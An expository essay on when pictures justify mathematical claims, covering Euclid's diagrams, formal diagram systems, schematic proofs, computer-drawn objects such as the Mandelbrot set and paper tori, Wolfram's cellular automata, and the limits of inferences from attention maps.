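The missing-square picture breaks Manders's rule because the viewer has to judge by eye that two edges form one straight line, and straightness is exact. The Pythagorean picture from the Zhoubi tradition would break it too if readers judged by eye that the tilted figure has square corners, which is why that step needed an argument about angles. The isosceles proof is more troublesome because whether E lies between A and C is co-exact, and the usual drawing shows this incorrectly. A figure is therefore safe to read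 only if it is drawn as the construction requires, and even then some of its co-exact features may be accidental.

*A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2009) gives an example of such an accident. Let a and b be points on a line L, let c and d be points on opposite sides of L, and let the line through c and d cross L at e. Any sketch will show e between c and d, and a typical sketch, a simple cross, will also show e between a and b. The first conclusion always holds, but the second doesn't, since a and b could both lie to the left of e. Turning the sketch by 90 degrees and swapping the labels a and b with c and d leaves the lines on the paper looking the same, but now e must lie between a and b and need not lie between c and d. The reader therefore has to know how the figure was constructed as well as what it looks like.

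### A list of permitted readings

Avigad and colleagues built a system, called E, that sets out which conclusions a reader may draw. A proof in E proceeds by constructing new points, lines and circles; reading co-exact facts from the diagram; comparing lengths, angles and areas; and carrying information between the diagram and these comparisons. E contains no drawings, and its "diagram" is the collection of co-exact facts that a drawing is supposed to convey.

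Euclid's proof that an outside angle of a triangle is larger than either of the opposite inside angles shows how the steps fit together. Euclid extends side bc of triangle abc to a point d. He then draws a line from b to e, the midpoint of ac, and extends it by its own length to a point f. Triangles abe and cfe match because two sides and the angle between them are equal, so the angle at a equals angle ecf. Euclid argues for this exact equality in words. He then relies on the figure to show that ecf lies inside the outside angle ecd, without comparing the sizes of two separate angles by eye. A whole is greater than its part, so the outside angle is larger than the angle at a.

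To keep proofs from relying on accidental features of a drawing, Nathaniel Miller's system required the reader to work through every arrangement that a construction could produce, and the number of cases could become unmanageable. John Mumma's first system allowed a single drawing but let the reader use only features that the construction guarantees, and E follows this approach. Avigad and colleagues prove that E is *sound*, meaning that it proves only claims that are true of ruler-and-compass constructions, and *complete*, meaning that it can prove every such claim that its language can express. They also describe how a computer could check proofs in E.

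This answers much of Russell's complaint, though partly by accepting it. The rules that Euclid left unstated are now listed, so the drawing is no longer needed to justify anything. Avigad and colleagues point out that readers who cover up a figure in the *Elements* can usually reconstruct it from the text, but will still imagine it to follow the proof. They leave open why a picture makes these steps so much easier.

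### One drawing on several planes

Błaszczyk and Petiurenko (2022), in *On diagrams accompanying reductio ad absurdum proofs in Euclid's Elements book I*, object that a drawing can't settle even the co-exact facts. Their main example is again the first proposition. On the ordinary plane, two circles of radius 1 with centres at (0, 0) and (0, 1) cross where y = 1/2 and x = ±√3/2. If the plane contains only points whose coordinates are fractions, neither crossing point exists, because √3 is not a fraction, and the circles never meet. Each circle still has points everywhere along its length, so the drawing looks the same even though a supposedly co-exact fact, whether the circles meet, has changed.

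They make a similar point about parallel lines with a plane whose coordinates may be infinitely small but never infinitely large. A line through (0, 0) with an infinitely small slope ε would reach a height of 1 only at x = 1/ε, which is infinite and so not on the plane. Infinitely many lines through that point therefore never meet the horizontal line y = 1, even though the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. No drawing of a limited region would show anything unusual.

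A globe gives a more familiar example. Three quarter-circles, one along the equator and two running up to the pole, form a triangle with three right angles. Its outside angles are also right angles, so they are no larger than the inside ones. In Euclid's construction, the point f now lands on the extended side, so the angle that should be only part of the outside angle equals all of it.

Błaszczyk and Petiurenko also examine figures of impossible configurations. In Proposition 7, Euclid wants to show that two different points on the same side of a line AB can't be equally far from A and also equally far from B. He supposes two such points, C and D, draws them, and compares angles in the figure until he reaches a contradiction. In Proposition 27, he draws a triangle formed by two lines that never meet. Neither figure has the properties that Euclid gives it, so the reader can't be discovering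 those properties by inspection.

This criticism works against the idea that a figure carries its co-exact information by itself. It is weaker against a system like E, which proves its results for planes where ruler-and-compass constructions work. Its rules therefore assume that the circles cross, and a reader who accepts those rules can check the step, even though the drawing alone doesn't show which plane it belongs to.

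### From a 4-by-4 square to every square

Another difficulty arises when a theorem covers infinitely many numbers but the picture shows only one. For example, in a 4-by-4 square of dots, the dots along two adjacent sides form an L of 7. Removing them leaves a 3-by-3 square, from which we can remove an L of 5 and then an L of 3, leaving one dot. So 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 4². Most people who see this conclude at once that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², but the picture shows only the case n = 4.

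The physicist Roger Penrose claimed in a 1995 lecture that a machine could not automate proofs of this sort. Jamnik, Bundy and Green (1999), in *On Automating Diagrammatic Proofs of Arithmetic Arguments*, responded with a program named Diamond. The user shows Diamond how to cut up two squares, such as those of side 3 and side 4. Diamond compares the two lists of cuts and generates a candidate general procedure, which is to cut one L off a square of side n + 1 and then repeat the procedure on the remaining square of side n. Jamnik, Bundy and Green call such a procedure a *schematic proof*.

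At this stage the procedure is only a guess from two examples. To justify it, Jamnik and colleagues use a principle of logic called the constructive omega-rule. It allows someone to conclude that a statement holds for every n if a single procedure produces a proof for each n, and it requires a demonstration that the procedure always works. An L with sides of n + 1 dots contains 2(n + 1) − 1 = 2n + 1 of them, because the two sides share a corner. Removing it from a square of side n + 1 leaves a square of side n, so

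(n + 1)² = (2n + 1) + n²

If the procedure breaks the smaller square into the first n odd numbers, it also breaks the larger one into the first n + 1. The procedure also works for the empty square, where there is nothing to cut, so it works for every n.

Diamond carries out this last step with symbols, because a drawing of a general n-by-n square would need an ellipsis, and the program has no reliable way to reason about the dots an ellipsis leaves out. Its success is a partial answer to Penrose, because the cuts come from the picture but an ordinary proof by induction about the cutting procedure guarantees that they work for every square.

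The guarantee matters because a procedure can work on every example tried and still fail later. Bundy, Jamnik and Fugard, in *What is a proof?*, analyse Augustin-Louis Cauchy's argument that every solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. His procedure is to remove one face, stretch the others flat, divide them into triangles with extra lines, and take away the triangles one at a time. Removing the first face lowers V − E + F by 1, and none of the later steps changes it. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the original total must have been 2.

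A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 gives the expected 2. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, which gives 4. Cauchy's instructions fail on the hollow cube because its inner and outer surfaces don't connect, so removing one face doesn't let you flatten them into a single sheet. Bundy and colleagues describe Cauchy's argument as a schematic proof without the final check. That would help explain why many people found it convincing, since the instructions work on the solids that come to mind first. Some of Cauchy's defenders replied that the hollow cube wasn't the right kind of solid. They could argue this because nobody had yet fixed the definition.

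### Pictures as evidence

James Robert Brown thinks some pictures need no such check. *Visual thinking and simplicity in proof* (Cain, 2018) discusses his view using a staircase of squares, with 1 in the first row, 2 in the second and n in the last. A diagonal line cuts off a triangle of area n²/2, and the half-squares that stick out beyond it add n/2, so the numbers from 1 to n add up to n²/2 + n/2. Brown found that mathematicians and philosophers disagreed about why this is convincing. About half thought the picture encodes a proof by induction, and the rest thought it merely suggests one. Brown himself holds that no induction is involved. He compares such diagrams to telescopes, as instruments that "help the unaided mind's eye".

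In Cain's account of how this might work, a viewer notices that the half-squares lie along a diagonal and concludes that the staircase must be as wide as it is high, without registering how many steps there are. The reasoning doesn't depend on the number of steps, so it applies to any number. But Cain admits that a trained viewer may be doing a quick induction without realising it.

The telescope comparison also suggests an objection. Astronomers trust telescopes because they have other ways to find out when one is producing a false image. The missing-square picture gives many people the same feeling of direct sight as the staircase, and arithmetic reveals the difference. Brown may be right that a good picture justifies belief, as a reliable witness does, but it is harder to see how a viewer could tell from the picture alone that it is good.

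Formulas can mislead too, and Cain's article contains an accidental example. A *partition* of a number is a way of writing it as a sum, such as 24 = 8 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1. If we draw each part as a left-aligned row of dots, swapping rows and columns gives another partition of 24, 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1. The swap shows that a number has as many partitions into at most m parts as partitions with no part larger than m. For comparison, Cain also defines the swap in symbols, where the i-th new part is the number of old parts "greater than" i. It should be the number that are at least i. As printed, the definition turns the partition of 24 into a partition of 19. Swapping the rows and columns of dots can't produce this error because it doesn't change the number of dots.

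### Diagrams with a grammar

Logicians have shown that some diagrams can follow rules as strict as those of any written language. In the 1990s Sun-Joo Shin did this for Venn diagrams, in which overlapping circles stand for groups of things. Shading a region means that nothing belongs to it, and a cross means that something does. Shin specified which drawings are allowed and how a reader may change them, such as by erasing a mark or combining two diagrams. She then proved that these changes never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and that they are enough to reach every conclusion that follows. Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy pursued a related idea with Hyperproof, a program in which students reason with both sentences and a picture of blocks on a board. The program checks the steps that pass from one to the other. Both projects establish that a diagram can be a legitimate part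 of a proof, but only for systems with a fixed vocabulary and modest subject matter.

*Who's Afraid of Mathematical Diagrams?* (De Toffoli, 2023) extends the case to diagrams that working mathematicians use. One of its examples is the Möbius band, a strip of paper with its ends joined after a half-twist. Mathematicians can draw it as a rectangle with an arrow up the left edge and an arrow down the right edge, meaning that the two edges are joined so that the arrows agree. To see what happens when the band is cut along its middle, one can cut the rectangle in half lengthwise, flip the lower half top to bottom, and join it to the upper half along one pair of matching ends. This makes a longer rectangle whose two remaining arrows point in the same direction, so joining those edges makes a cylinder.

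Each of these moves corresponds to a precise operation on surfaces. In the version for surfaces without edges, such as the sphere and the ring-shaped torus, every correctly formed diagram represents such a surface, and every such surface has a diagram. De Toffoli argues that the usual danger of generalising from one drawing hardly arises here. The lengths and angles of the rectangle carry no meaning, so a reader can't accidentally rely on them. The same feature limits what the diagrams can show. For example, a real paper band comes out twisted when it is cut down the middle, but the arrows don't record twists.

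She also makes the stronger claim that some diagrams are essential to their proofs. One could replace the arrows with a string of letters, but she thinks this would produce a different proof, much as translating a poem produces a different poem. Whether she is right depends on when two proofs count as the same, which she acknowledges varies with the context. The weaker claim is enough for a diagram to be checkable. A reader of an arrow diagram knows which marks have meaning (the directions and the pairing of the edges), which don't (the thickness of the lines), and which changes are allowed. A reader of a heatmap usually knows at most which marks have meaning, because the colours stand for computed scores but there is no rule for what one may conclude from a bright patch.

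A designer can also draw a picture to answer a sceptic's objections. Förster, Klesen and colleagues (2024) imagine a network administrator who has to convince a manager that two halves of a computer network communicate through a single switch. A standard drawing with all the machines in a circle hides this. A second drawing puts the switch between two clusters, but an engineer objects that another cable might run behind it. The administrator then moves the switch to one side, so that any such cable would be visible. The final drawing is uglier than the others and has more crossings, but it presents a single claim and a doubter has very little to check. Förster and colleagues call this a *visual certificate*. Some researchers hope for comparable guarantees about explanations of neural networks.

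### From computer picture to proof

Computers make it easy to draw objects that nobody has yet proved anything about. The Mandelbrot set is the best-known example. A point c of the plane belongs to it if the numbers produced by starting at zero and repeatedly squaring the current number and adding c stay within bounds forever. A program can test only a limited number of points, each for a limited number of steps, so every image of the set is an approximation.

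Harriss and Stange (2026), in *Mathematical Illustration*, recount the history of an early image of the Mandelbrot set. Benoit Mandelbrot noticed small specks around the main shape and wrote in a 1980 paper that they seemed to be disconnected from it. The publisher removed the specks, thinking this would improve the image, and Mandelbrot drew them back by hand on the copies he gave out. In 1982 Adrien Douady and John Hubbard proved that the set is connected. The specks were real, but the filaments joining them to the rest of it were too fine for the image to show.

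Being in one piece is a co-exact property for two overlapping discs, but it isn't safe to read from an image made of sample points, which can miss a connecting filament narrower than the spacing between points. What counts as a small error depends on how the picture was made, so a rule that suits ruler-and-compass drawings may not suit computer graphics.

Richard Schwartz's work on paper tori went better because he worked out how much error his picture could tolerate. A torus is the surface of a ring, and a flat torus is the abstract surface made by joining the opposite sides of a parallelogram. Surprisingly, one can fold some flat tori in ordinary space from paper triangles, without stretching the paper. The triangles must not pass through each other, and the angles around each corner must add up to exactly 360 degrees, as they do on a flat sheet. In *Vertex-Minimal Paper Tori* (2025), Schwartz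 asked how few corners such a shape can have. The fewest known at the time was nine.

He had a computer place eight points at random on a sphere and keep the arrangements whose triangles didn't cross. It then nudged the points repeatedly to bring the sum of the angles at each one closer to 360 degrees. After much experimenting, the program found a symmetrical example that looked right to about 16 decimal places. Schwartz improved this to 400 places, and a colleague, Peter Doyle, computed the first million digits of the coordinates.

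Agreement to a million digits is not a proof, because the true angles could differ from 360 degrees at the next digit. Schwartz varied three of the heights in his model and recorded how the angles changed. Small changes in the heights changed the angles predictably and could produce any nearby combination of angles. A version of the inverse function theorem, a standard result from calculus, then guarantees that some choice of heights within 10⁻³² of those in his model makes all the angles exactly 360 degrees. He also showed that the triangles stay clear of each other even under much larger movements. So a paper torus with eight corners exists, although nobody has written down its exact coordinates.

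Harriss and Stange see this as a precise version of Manders's distinction. Whether the triangles cross is a co-exact property, so Schwartz could establish that they don't from an approximate model once he had calculated a margin for error. Flatness is an exact property, so it needed a theorem. The same division appears in *A Universal 8-Vertex Origami Torus Triangulation* (2026), in which Doyle, Lander and colleagues placed eight points at random a billion times. About 9 in every 100,000 arrangements gave a torus that didn't cross itself, but random placement will never produce a perfectly flat one.

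Pictures continued to supply candidates in that later work. Schwartz and Peter Doyle had built eight-cornered tori of almost every shape, but some were missing, including all those made from rectangles. In the summer of 2026, Fabian Lander and Steve Trettel were preparing a poster for Schwartz's birthday conference when their software produced some of the missing shapes. In September, Lander's *The two most symmetric flat tori as eight-vertex paper tori* (2026) proved two important cases, and by November the group had a proof for every shape, using a single pattern of triangles. The previous pattern that covered every shape needed 1,217 corners.

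### Certain but unenlightening

Some proofs have the opposite weakness from the pictures in this history. Anyone with a computer can check them, but they do little to explain why the result is true. Bundy and colleagues give a small example, which involves moving the first item of a list to the back as many times as there are items. The list a, b, c becomes b, c, a, then c, a, b, and finally a, b, c again. Almost everyone sees that any list will return to its starting order.

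A formal proof by induction is surprisingly awkward. Knowing the result for a list of two items doesn't immediately help with three, because after the first move the remaining two moves act on a list of three. One solution is to prove something more general: if a list consists of a block L followed by a block K, then moving as many items as L contains leaves K followed by L. People find this statement harder to judge than the original one. A computer will accept the proof, but it probably doesn't match the reason that anyone had for believing the result. (Bundy and colleagues suspect that people run through a typical example in their heads, though they had only informal reports to go on.)

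By 2026 AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had wanted for decades, and the same gap appeared on a larger scale. Harriss and Stange write that a result can now be "certified but unilluminating", and ask what mathematicians gain from a correct proof of a famous conjecture that none of them can follow. They quote the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on AI and mathematics with thousands of signatories, which counts understanding and judgment among the products of mathematics. Harriss and Stange propose giving illustration more weight in research, alongside proof.

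Unlike a persuasive picture, such a proof gives a conclusion that is safe to build on, whether or not anyone finds it illuminating. But this holds only for the statement as the computer received it. The Leiden Declaration warns that errors can enter when someone translates between a concept as mathematicians understand it and its encoding for a machine. A reader who can't follow the proof can still compare the encoded statement with the theorem it is meant to express, though this takes some understanding of the subject.

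## A disputed case: the pictures in Wolfram's "A New Kind of Science"

Many of the pictures in Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* show *cellular automata*, grids of cells that change colour step by step, following a fixed rule applied to each cell and its neighbours. In the simplest ones every cell is black or white, so a computer can work out each cell exactly. The book's pictures therefore mostly avoid the problem with Mandelbrot's early image of his set, which was misleading because a program had sampled only some of the points. Reviewers still disagreed with Wolfram, sometimes bitterly, about what the pictures are evidence for.

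Wolfram is a physicist who led the development of the software Mathematica. He began the book in 1991 and published it through his own company in May 2002. It has 1,280 pages and 973 pictures, according to Gray's February 2003 review, *A Mathematician Looks at Wolfram's New Kind of Science*. Wolfram argues that very simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour, and that much of the complexity in nature arises this way.

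The last chapter makes a broader claim, which Wolfram calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. Gray found no definitive statement of it and pieced one together. In Gray's version, almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally sophisticated, because almost all of them are *universal*. A universal system can carry out any calculation that a computer can, given the right starting pattern. Gray complained that Wolfram hardly defined "obviously simple", so applying the principle depends a good deal on judging the output by eye.

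### Wolfram's case for pictures

Wolfram observed in *A New Kind of Science* that scientists have tended to prefer numerical summaries to pictures that show every element of a system. He thought he could not have found most of the phenomena in the book without such pictures. A summary could hide them. For example, a chessboard and a random scatter of black and white squares can both be half black, so the proportion of black squares doesn't distinguish them, though they are easy to tell apart by eye.

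Some scientists who saw the pictures assumed that the right analysis would show they were simple after all. Wolfram replied that even the most advanced mathematical and statistical methods "tend to be no more powerful than our eyes" at finding regularities.

Wolfram also questioned whether proofs are more reliable than experiments. People who write proofs can make hidden assumptions too, as in the old "proof" that every triangle has two equal sides. He wrote that he had come to trust systematic computer experiments "much more than I trust all but the simplest proofs".

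Part of Wolfram's case is clearly right. A computation with whole cells involves no rounding, and finding an automaton with some property proves that such an automaton exists. Someone who doubts that a two-colour rule can turn a short row of cells into something nearly round after 400 steps only needs to see one that does.

Wolfram acknowledged that small changes in how he drew a picture could greatly affect what people noticed. He printed the same picture twice, with the colours reversed on every second row of one copy. The same change turns a chessboard into vertical stripes.

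### Rule 90 and Rule 30 by hand

The simplest automata in the book consist of a single row of cells, each black or white. A picture of one shows the starting row at the top and each later row below the one before. A cell's new colour depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight assigned colours as the digits of a binary number.

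With 1 for black and 0 for white, two of these rules are

Rule 90: new cell = left + right (mod 2)

Rule 30: new cell = left + centre + right + (centre × right) (mod 2)

where "mod 2" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 2. Starting from a single black cell, they give these rows, each one cell wider at both ends than the last:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
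| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Applying it twice adds the cell two places to the left, the cell two places to the right, and the original cell counted twice. Twice anything is 0 mod 2, so the original cell drops out. Doubling again and again gives, for the cell at position x after t steps,

aₜ₊ₘ(x) = aₜ(x − m) + aₜ(x + m) (mod 2), when m is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

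A million is the sum of seven powers of 2, so anyone can find a cell's colour after a million steps in seven jumps, by adding up 128 cells of the starting row. No one has found such a shortcut for Rule 30. Its formula multiplies the centre and right cells, which stops the terms from cancelling, and Gray knew of no formula that predicts the colour at a given position.

The two pictures look different when they start from a single black cell, because Rule 90 produces triangles nested inside triangles. From most other starting rows they look very similar, as Gray points out. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives one reason. If the color of each starting cell is chosen by a fair coin flip, each later cell also has a probability of one half of being black under either rule.

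The proof in that paper relies on the false lemma that adding anything to a fair coin toss (mod 2) gives another fair toss, even if what is added depends on the toss. The lemma fails when a toss is added to itself, because the sum is always 0. But the result is correct. Under both rules, reversing the colour of the starting cell t places to the left of a given cell always reverses the given cell's colour after t steps, whatever the colours of the other starting cells. That starting cell's colour is a fair toss independent of the others, so the given cell is equally likely to be black or white after t steps.

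Wolfram sorted automata into four classes. Those in Class 1 settle into a single state, those in Class 2 end in simple fixed or repeating patterns, those in Class 3 look random, and those in Class 4 combine disorder with small structures that move and collide. He put both Rule 90 and Rule 30 in Class 3, according to Gray mainly because of how their pictures look.

This makes Rule 90 a counterexample to the idea that eyes are as good as other methods. In a picture grown from a random row, any cell and the two cells 64 rows above it, 64 places to the left and right, always include an even number of black cells. Hardly anyone would notice this by looking, but two lines of algebra prove it for every cell. In Wolfram's favour, a viewer who also looked at the picture grown from a single cell would see that Rule 90 is much more orderly than Rule 30.

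Gray found other automata that the classes don't fit. Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, can behave like Class 1, 2 or 3 depending on the starting row. A two-dimensional rule in the book turns a random grid into larger and larger patches of a single colour, and none of the four descriptions covers that.

### The growing disc

Gray also tested a picture of black cells spreading outwards on a flat grid. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A cell with exactly three black neighbours becomes black, a cell with five or more becomes white, and every other cell keeps its colour. (Wolfram's caption leaves out cells with no black neighbours, but the code number he gives for the rule, 746, settles that they keep their colour too.)

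Wolfram started with a row of seven black cells and printed the result after 400 steps. He wrote in the caption that the shape "closely approximates a circle" and that its radius after t steps is about 0.37t, which gives the printed disc a radius of about 148 cells. In another caption, on the page *The Phenomenon of Continuity* in Wolfram Science's online edition, he wrote that the growing shape becomes "increasingly smooth".

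Gray ran the same rule from a different starting pattern that Matthew Cook, a former employee of Wolfram's company, had discovered. The pattern produced the familiar disc for roughly 2,700 steps. At around step 2,750, when the disc had a radius of about 1,000 cells, a spike shot out of its left side. The area around the spike filled in, leaving a peak that seemed permanent.

A note on the journal's cover explains how this happens. The rule allows a small heart-shaped pattern that grows in only one direction, by two cells every four steps, or half a cell per step. The edge of the disc advances by only about 0.37 cells per step, so a heart that forms there by chance outruns the disc, gaining about 130 cells every thousand steps.

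From Wolfram's starting row, Gray saw no peak in more than 10,000 steps, after which his computer became too slow to continue. He conjectured that the irregular edge must eventually produce a peak or some other odd feature, but in 2003 nobody knew whether it would. Wolfram later used more cautious wording, describing the rule in *Almost-Circular Cellular Automaton* (2011) as "often producing" a nearly circular boundary.

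The picture was correct. It shows what happens in 400 steps from one starting row, and anyone with a computer can confirm it. The formula 0.37t is a claim about every t, and the description of an increasingly smooth shape is about the long run. No number of steps could establish either claim, though one run could count against the idea that this rule always makes discs.

Gray concluded that "Computer experiments cannot be trusted," which goes too far, since he learned about the peak from a computer experiment. The 10,000 steps without a peak are also some evidence for Wolfram, at least for his particular starting row. A fairer conclusion is that an experiment supports claims about the starting patterns, grid sizes and numbers of steps tried, and that extending those claims further needs a reason.

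### A threshold that wasn't there

A simpler automaton shows how badly such an extension can fail. In *bootstrap percolation*, a white cell on a flat grid becomes black if at least two of its four neighbours are black, and black cells stay black. Gray uses this example, which isn't in Wolfram's book, because it fooled some experimenters.

On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, if a random 3% of cells start black, the process usually stops within about 60 steps and leaves separate black rectangles on a white background. If 5% start black, the whole grid usually turns black. Any starting density above zero will almost certainly fill a large enough grid, although some researchers concluded that there was a critical density between 3% and 5%.

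A black rectangle expands whenever there is a black cell beside one of its edges. The white cell next to that cell, along the same edge, then touches two black cells and turns black, and so on until the whole row is filled. At a density of 3%, the chance that the row beside a 200-cell edge contains no black cells is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. A rectangle of that size is therefore likely to keep growing, and it becomes less likely to stop as it gets larger. Such rectangles are so rare that a grid of a million cells usually has none, but a big enough grid will contain one.

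Michael Aizenman and Joel Lebowitz worked out how the threshold depends on the size of the grid, and Alexander Holroyd later found the exact limit. For a grid with L cells per side and a threshold density p, the product p × log L approaches π²/18 (about 0.55) as L increases. For L = 1,000, this gives a threshold of nearly 8%, well above the 3% to 5% in the experiments. The formula is accurate only for grids far larger than anyone was drawing, so the pictures would have been a poor guide even to someone who knew the theorem.

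### Guesses that others proved

Pictures also led Wolfram to at least one good conjecture. Rule 110, another of the 256 rules, starts from a single black cell and produces a changing mixture of regular stripes, moving structures and apparent disorder. Wolfram wondered whether the structures would all cancel out or fill the whole pattern, and thought the only sure way to find out was to run the automaton for as long as necessary. This worked because the pattern becomes predictable after 2,780 steps. Someone watching a pattern that never settled down would not know when to stop.

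Gray reports that around 1985 Wolfram conjectured that Rule 110 is universal. Cook proved it in the 1990s while working for him. Shalizi, in *A Rare Blend of Monster Raving Egomania and Utter Batshit Insanity*, instead remembers that in 1985 Wolfram considered universality obviously impossible for such a simple rule. Shalizi is not a neutral witness, since by his own account Wolfram's lawyers once threatened to sue him and his co-authors for citing Cook's proof.

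In his proof, Cook arranged the moving structures in the pictures so that their collisions carry out the steps of a *cyclic tag system*. Such a system repeatedly deletes the first symbol of a string and, if that symbol was a 1, appends the next block from a fixed, repeating list. Cyclic tag systems can imitate any computer, so Rule 110 can too. The proof depends on carefully chosen starting rows and establishes nothing specific about the single-cell picture, which becomes predictable. Gray, who had read the proof, thought that it "just barely works" and took this as a sign of how risky the conjecture had been.

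Cook had agreed not to disclose the proof until the book came out, and Wolfram threatened legal action when Cook presented it at a conference. So most readers couldn't check the argument for several years. It eventually appeared under Cook's name in a journal that Wolfram runs, and other people can now build on it. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) shows that three even simpler rules, repeated in turn along the row, can reproduce Rule 110.

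Something similar happened with Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Wolfram had suggested in the book that a machine with only two states and three symbols might be universal. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* (2007) invited people to settle the question. Scientific American's *A New Kind of Science Author Pays Brainy Undergrad $25,000* reports that the winner was a 20-year-old engineering student named Smith, who had heard about the prize in an online chat room.

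These successes are good evidence that Wolfram knew which systems were worth studying, but weaker evidence for the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which covers almost everything that doesn't look simple. Because of this principle, Wolfram believes that Rule 30 is also universal, a belief Gray called "sheer wishful thinking".

### Is Rule 30 random?

The column of cells running straight down from the first black cell in Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. It looks like a series of coin tosses, and for years Mathematica used it to generate random numbers. Gray summarizes Wolfram's working definition of randomness as looking random and passing the standard statistical tests. Shalizi objects that how interesting something looks depends partly on the viewer. He prefers to measure algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the sequence. By that measure, even the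 first billion cells of the column are simple, because a few lines of code generate them all.

Wolfram also argued that Rule 30's randomness comes from the rule itself, unlike the randomness in chaos, where tiny disturbances grow until they change everything. As evidence, he allowed cells to be shades of grey, disturbed each one slightly at every step, and found that the pattern stayed the same. Gray showed that every rule passes this test. In a slightly simplified version of Wolfram's procedure, each step ends by applying a function that pushes values close to 0 or 1 even closer, such as 3x² − 2x³, which turns 0.95 into 0.993. The disturbances therefore fade before they can affect anything, whichever rule is running. Trying the test on Rule 254, which spreads black in both directions, would have exposed the problem, much as running an interpretability method on a network with random weights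 can expose a problem with the method.

By 2019 Wolfram wanted proofs. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, asked in what sense the column is really random and whether anyone can prove it. He offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions:

- Does the column never settle into a repeating pattern?
- Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
- Does working out the nth cell always take at least about n steps of effort?

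All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about unsolved problems. Wolfram's team has computed a billion cells of the column without finding a repeating pattern. This rules out a short pattern that begins early, but not one that begins after two billion cells.

Erica Jen showed that, from any start with finitely many black cells, at most one column of Rule 30 can eventually repeat. Nobody has shown that the centre column isn't that exception. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proves that the centre column can't eventually become permanently white or permanently black. In Rule 30, the colour of a cell's left neighbour can be calculated from the cell's own colour, its right neighbour's colour and the cell's next colour. If the centre stays white for ever, and the starting row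 isn't all white, this calculation puts infinitely many black cells on the left of the starting row, so the start can't have had only finitely many. The next case, in which the column eventually alternates between black and white, remains open.

Condrey gives an example of how little the first few rows may reveal. The starting row has two black cells with one white cell between them. Under Rule 90 the middle cell stays white forever, because its neighbours mirror each other and so always add up to 0 (mod 2). Under Rule 30 it also stays white for two steps, then turns black on the third.

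A finite computation can sometimes prove something about the whole infinite column. A small machine can generate some complicated-looking sequences by reading the binary digits of n and outputting the nth term. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) uses the first 131,072 cells of the column to show that any such machine for Rule 30, reading the digits from right to left, needs at least 8,191 states. The paper takes 8,191 series of cells from the column and checks that they all differ. Each series requires its own state, and computing more cells can't make two different series identical. The paper leaves the prize questions unanswered.

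People also continue to find patterns in the picture by eye. In October 2026, a contributor to the website noticed that white triangles appear at regular intervals along the disorderly right edge. For example, rows 2 and 6 have two white cells just inside the edge, row 4 has three and row 8 has five. The number of white cells depends on how many times the row number can be divided by 2, and the website gives a proof that the pattern continues for ever. But the proof covers only the edge, and the centre column gets further from it with every row.

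### Spots and shells

A picture of an automaton proves even less about animals than about the automaton's own later behaviour. The book has pictures that resemble leopard spots, mollusc shells and snowflakes. Wolfram suggested that nature often works by similarly simple rules, but two quite different processes can produce the same pattern. Shalizi argues in his review that an automaton that makes spots may give a rough idea of how leopards could get theirs, but it doesn't establish that they do get them that way. He adds that someone satisfied with the resemblance won't think to ask why leopards have spots and polar bears don't.

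Biologists had already faced this problem with a theory that Alan Turing proposed in the 1950s, in which two chemicals react and spread through tissue at different speeds. Computer simulations of it produce convincing pictures of animal coats and butterfly wings. When Shalizi wrote most of his review, in 2002, biologists had spent decades looking for such a pair of chemicals in a real animal and, he said, had found none. He added a correction in 2012 because researchers had found a fairly convincing pair that forms stripes in the roof of the mouth in mammals. The evidence came from experiments on tissue, since the pictures had been just as lifelike before the discovery. It supported Turing's mechanism in the mouth but didn't settle how leopards get their spots. Similarly, a heatmap may highlight a sensible part of a photograph even though the network reached its answer by another route.

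Wolfram's current claims about biology are partly more modest. In *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*, Wolfram (2026) describes "ruliobiology", the study of simple rules that change through a process like natural selection. He says it is meant only to capture the essence of some core features of biology, not to model any particular living system. He also now considers natural selection a necessary ingredient. According to Gray, he had argued in the 2002 book that nature's complexity could be explained without it.

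This avoids most of Shalizi's objection, since Wolfram no longer needs a picture to match the way a particular animal develops. It also makes the claim harder to test. A finding that some shell forms its pattern in a completely different way from an automaton would count against a model of that shell, but not against a framework that was never supposed to describe it.

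## Mathematical limits: what cannot be inferred from an interpretability figure

Two networks can produce the same interpretability figure but behave differently, or behave alike but produce different figures. Examples with only a few numbers prove both points for attention maps, saliency maps and feature visualisations.

### Different attention maps, same output

Suppose a model combines information from two positions in a text that have the same value vector v. Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9v + 0.1v = v, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 also give v. The two attention maps highlight different words, but the rest of the model receives the same numbers.

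Different attention weights can give the same output even when the value vectors differ. If three positions have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), then the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both give (½, ½). *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves a general version of this. A head's output at each position contains only as many numbers as a value vector, so in a long enough text the output doesn't determine the weights. Value vectors in the original Transformer have 64 entries, and the weights must sum to 1. In a text with 500 positions, there are at least 500 − 64 − 1 = 435 independent ways to change one row of the attention map slightly without changing the head's output.

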